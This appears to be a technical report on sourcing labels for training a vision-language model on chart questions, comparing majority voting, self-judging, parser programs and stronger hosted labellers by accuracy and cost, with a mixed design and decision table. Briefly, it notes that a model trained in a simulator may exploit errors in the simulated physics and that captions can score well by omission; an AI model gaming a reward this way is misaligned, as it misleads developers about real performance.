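CharXiv, a test of chart understanding, has 1,000 validation charts from research papers. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, each chart comes with one free-form reasoning question, marked by exact match. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scores 84.5% on these questions without tools and 88.7% with them. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Qwen3-VL-8B's score as 46.4%.

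At 84.5% accuracy, Gemini 3.7 Flash would give 8,450 correct labels and 1,550 wrong ones. That accuracy is lower than the programs', but it was measured on CharXiv questions, which are probably much harder than the VQS template questions. Even a small model's majority vote was right on 76% of the template questions, so Gemini might match or beat the programs on them.

On specialised charts, its labels could be much worse. Chartography, one of the tests on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, covers survival curves, contour maps, candlestick charts and other professional graphics. The best model scored 71.6% on this test.

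The cost of labelling N questions is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})}{10^6}$$

where t is the number of tokens per question and p the price per million tokens, for input and output. Google Cloud counts an image as 258 to 1,120 tokens, depending on the model. With the question and instructions, 1,500 input tokens is a reasonable allowance. The table also assumes 1,000 output tokens for some reasoning and an answer. It uses Google Cloud's prices for the Gemini models, OpenAI's price list for the GPT-6 models, and the August price in Google DeepMind's comparison for GPT-5.6 Terra.

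| Model | Chart test | Score | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | CharXiv | 84.5% | $0.75 / $3.75 | $49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | CharXiv | 85.9% | $2 / $12 | $150 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Chartography | 53.6% | $2 / $10 | $130 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Chartography | 71.6% | $4 / $20 | $260 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Chartography | 71.0% | $10 / $50 | $650 |

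Labeling the set with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $520, based on the prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. As a check on these estimates, Roboflow's *Claude Opus 4 vs GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 costs an average of $0.021 per image question, or $210 for 10,000.

The price of Gemini 3.7 Flash doubles on January 1, 2027, but Google Cloud charges half price for requests that can wait. OpenAI takes 30% to 40% off eligible background requests for some of its models. Answer length affects the bill more than either discount. If Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 10,000 tokens per question instead of 1,000, the bill would rise from $49 to $386, and the model's benchmark score may depend on long reasoning.

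### Computing time for the other three

The price of a similar small model gives a rough estimate of the other methods' computing costs. LM Market Cap's *Google AI pricing* lists Gemma 3 4B at $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens. The estimates below use these prices and again allow 1,500 input tokens per request with an image.

| Source of the labels | Work for the model | Estimated cost |
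|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Five answers per question, up to 256 tokens each | $4 |
| Self-judge | The same five answers and a verdict on each | $7 |
| Programs with fact check | Training data for the parser, then records and fact checks for the questions | $38 |

About $33 of the last figure pays for the parser's training data. In VQS, the parser wrote four records for each of 12,000 images, and the audited records contained about eight claims each, which gives about 374,000 claims to check. The estimate includes processing the image again for every claim, so reusing the processed image would remove much of this cost.

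Actual runs can cost several times more, because rented processors are often idle and fine-tuning the parser costs extra. Labelling for RLAIF-V, for instance, took 48 hours on eight A100s. Even so, computing would probably cost much less than 60 hours of a programmer's time. Training the solver also takes more computation than voting. With the VQS settings, training samples about 197,000 answers whichever labels it uses, almost four times as many as voting.

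### A mixed design

A developer can combine these methods by using programs where they work, a stronger model for the remaining questions, and people for a small audit. This assumes that the model provider's terms allow training on its labels. The developer may need to revise the plan after each step.

1. People answer 300 typical chart questions for the fixed test set, which takes about five hours at a minute each. The developer tests both models on them. If the stronger model gets 94% or more of the template-type questions right, it can label everything and the programs are unnecessary. If the seed model cannot read axis labels and numbers, a different seed is the better choice. Deng and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills that are costly to add through self-improvement alone.
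2. The programs label 7,600 questions, with about 430 errors. If a sample shows that fewer than about 87% of the labels are correct, the developer should improve the parser before training, since a 2B solver got worse when it trained on computed answers that were 86.8% correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash could write the records instead, for about $88 at 2,048 output tokens per chart, though this combination is untested.
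3. The stronger model labels the other 2,400 questions for about $12. At 84.5% accuracy it adds 2,028 correct labels and 372 wrong ones. The full set then has 9,202 correct labels and 798 wrong ones. These leftover questions are probably harder than average, and some may refer to bars that the parser invented, so the model should be free to reject a question. If its labels are no more accurate than the seed model's votes, it is better to leave these questions out.
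4. People check 150 of the programs' labels and 150 of the stronger model's, which takes another five hours. At the expected accuracies, the margins of error are about 4 and 6 points. If the programs' labels turn out to be well below 90% correct, the stronger model can answer those 7,600 questions too, for $37. Training would then use only the answers on which both agree. At the original rates and with independent errors, this leaves about 6,060 correct labels and at most 66 wrong ones.
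5. The developer trains one copy of the seed model on these labels and another on majority votes for the same questions. If the second copy does as well on the test set, voting is enough for later rounds.

Whether the programs are worth writing depends on the number of questions. With 10,000 questions, the mixed design produces 752 fewer wrong labels than using the stronger model for everything. In the same 60 hours, people could check 3,600 of the stronger model's labels by hand and correct about 560, so the programs are the better choice. With fewer than about 7,400 questions, hand-checking would be better. Reusing the programs on new charts or in later rounds lowers that threshold. The threshold rises if the stronger model is more accurate on these questions, and at 94.4% accuracy the programs have no advantage.

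A developer who needs results quickly could reasonably start with the stronger model alone. The evidence for this approach is also more direct. Yang, Yan and colleagues trained a student on written solutions, and it nearly matched its teacher on ChartQA, although they used human answers to help choose those solutions.

### Four changes to the task

#### Open-ended captions

If the task is to write a paragraph describing a chart or photograph, no program can compute the best answer, so RLAIF-V's design is better. In it, another model checks the seed model's captions claim by claim. Two captions for each of 10,000 images, with eight claims per caption, require 160,000 checks. At 1,500 input tokens each, these would cost about $180 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

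RLAIF-V is good evidence that this reduces false statements, but weaker evidence that the captions become clearer or more useful, because a caption can score well by leaving things out. If readers prefer the seed model's captions in a blind comparison, the labels also need to cover completeness.

#### Private medical images

If images may not leave the building, the developer cannot send them to a hosted model but can still use an outside labeller that runs on local hardware. Wizwand lists CharXiv scores of 79.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 65.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B, both open-weight models. If the private images were charts of patients' vital signs, the mixed design could use Qwen3.5-27B for the 2,400 leftover questions. If it labelled 79.5% of those correctly, the whole set would have 918 wrong labels instead of 798.

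Chart scores are poor evidence of how well a design will work on X-rays or tissue samples. In the safest design for those images, doctors label a test set and a sample of the training data, and a local model labels only the kinds of question on which it has proved accurate. There is little evidence that self-improvement works on such images. VisPlay's training collection included medical images, but its reported gains come from general benchmarks. If the doctors find that the local model makes the same mistakes as the seed model, they will have to supply the labels themselves.

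#### A seed model near the best available

When the seed model is about as accurate as any labeller, another model's answers add little unless that model makes different mistakes. Programs then become more attractive because their accuracy doesn't depend on finding a better model, although a parser still has to read the chart.

The model may also be able to teach itself by labelling charts with tools, then training on those labels to answer without tools. This could work if tools make its answers much more accurate, which varies by model. On CharXiv, tools raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 77.0% to 88.3%, roughly halving its errors. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that they raised Gemini 3.5 Flash only from 84.2% to 84.9% and left Gemini 3.1 Pro almost unchanged. A developer should measure the gain from tools before building a pipeline around it. These are test scores,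 so they do not show how much a model would learn from the labels.

The gain will probably be small in any case. In VQS, models of all three sizes reached a training reward of about 0.80, but training changed 7.8% of the 2B model's benchmark answers and only 4.9% of the 8B model's. Less of what the larger model learned carried over to other tests.

#### A task with a simulator

Some tasks have a simulator that shows whether an action worked, so the model can try many actions and train on the results without a vote or a judge. Deng and colleagues mention the card game Blackjack and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They describe feedback from a simulator as robust but difficult to set up for many tasks.

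The simulator is a strong choice when its rules define the whole task, as in a card game. It is a weaker choice for a robot, because the model may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics. If success rises in the simulator but not in real trials, the developer should fix the simulator or collect real attempts.

Similarly, a program that draws charts can compute the answers from the same data, without a parser. The labels are correct as long as the program and the drawing are, and each new chart costs almost nothing. The main risk is that the drawn charts don't look enough like users' charts. A test on 300 real charts would reveal this problem, and mixing in real charts with labels from the other methods would reduce the risk.

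### Decision table

| Situation | Design to try first | Main cost | Strength of the evidence | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7,400 chart questions that fit templates | Programs, a stronger model for the rest, a human audit | About 60 hours of programming | Moderate for the programs' labels; the combination is untested | The stronger model is at least 94% accurate on the same questions |
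| Fewer or more varied chart questions | A stronger model for all labels, a human audit | $49 to $650 per 10,000 labels | Fairly strong for ordinary charts, weak for specialised ones | The audit finds many errors of one kind that a program could avoid |
| A seed model whose votes are usually right, and a small budget | Majority vote | A few dollars of computing | Mixed; some models get worse | The score on the human-labelled test set falls |
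| Open-ended captions | Another model checks each claim, then DPO | About $180 for 160,000 checks | Strong for fewer false statements, weak for overall quality | Readers prefer the seed model's captions |
| Private medical images | A local open model, with doctors labelling a sample | Doctors' time and local hardware | Weak | The local model repeats the seed model's mistakes |
| A seed model near the best available | Programs, or the same model with tools as labeller | Programming and extra computing | Moderate for programs, weak for training on tool-assisted labels | Tools do not make the model more accurate |
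| A task with a reliable simulator | Train on the simulator's results | Building the simulator | Strong if its rules are the whole task | Real results do not improve with simulated ones |
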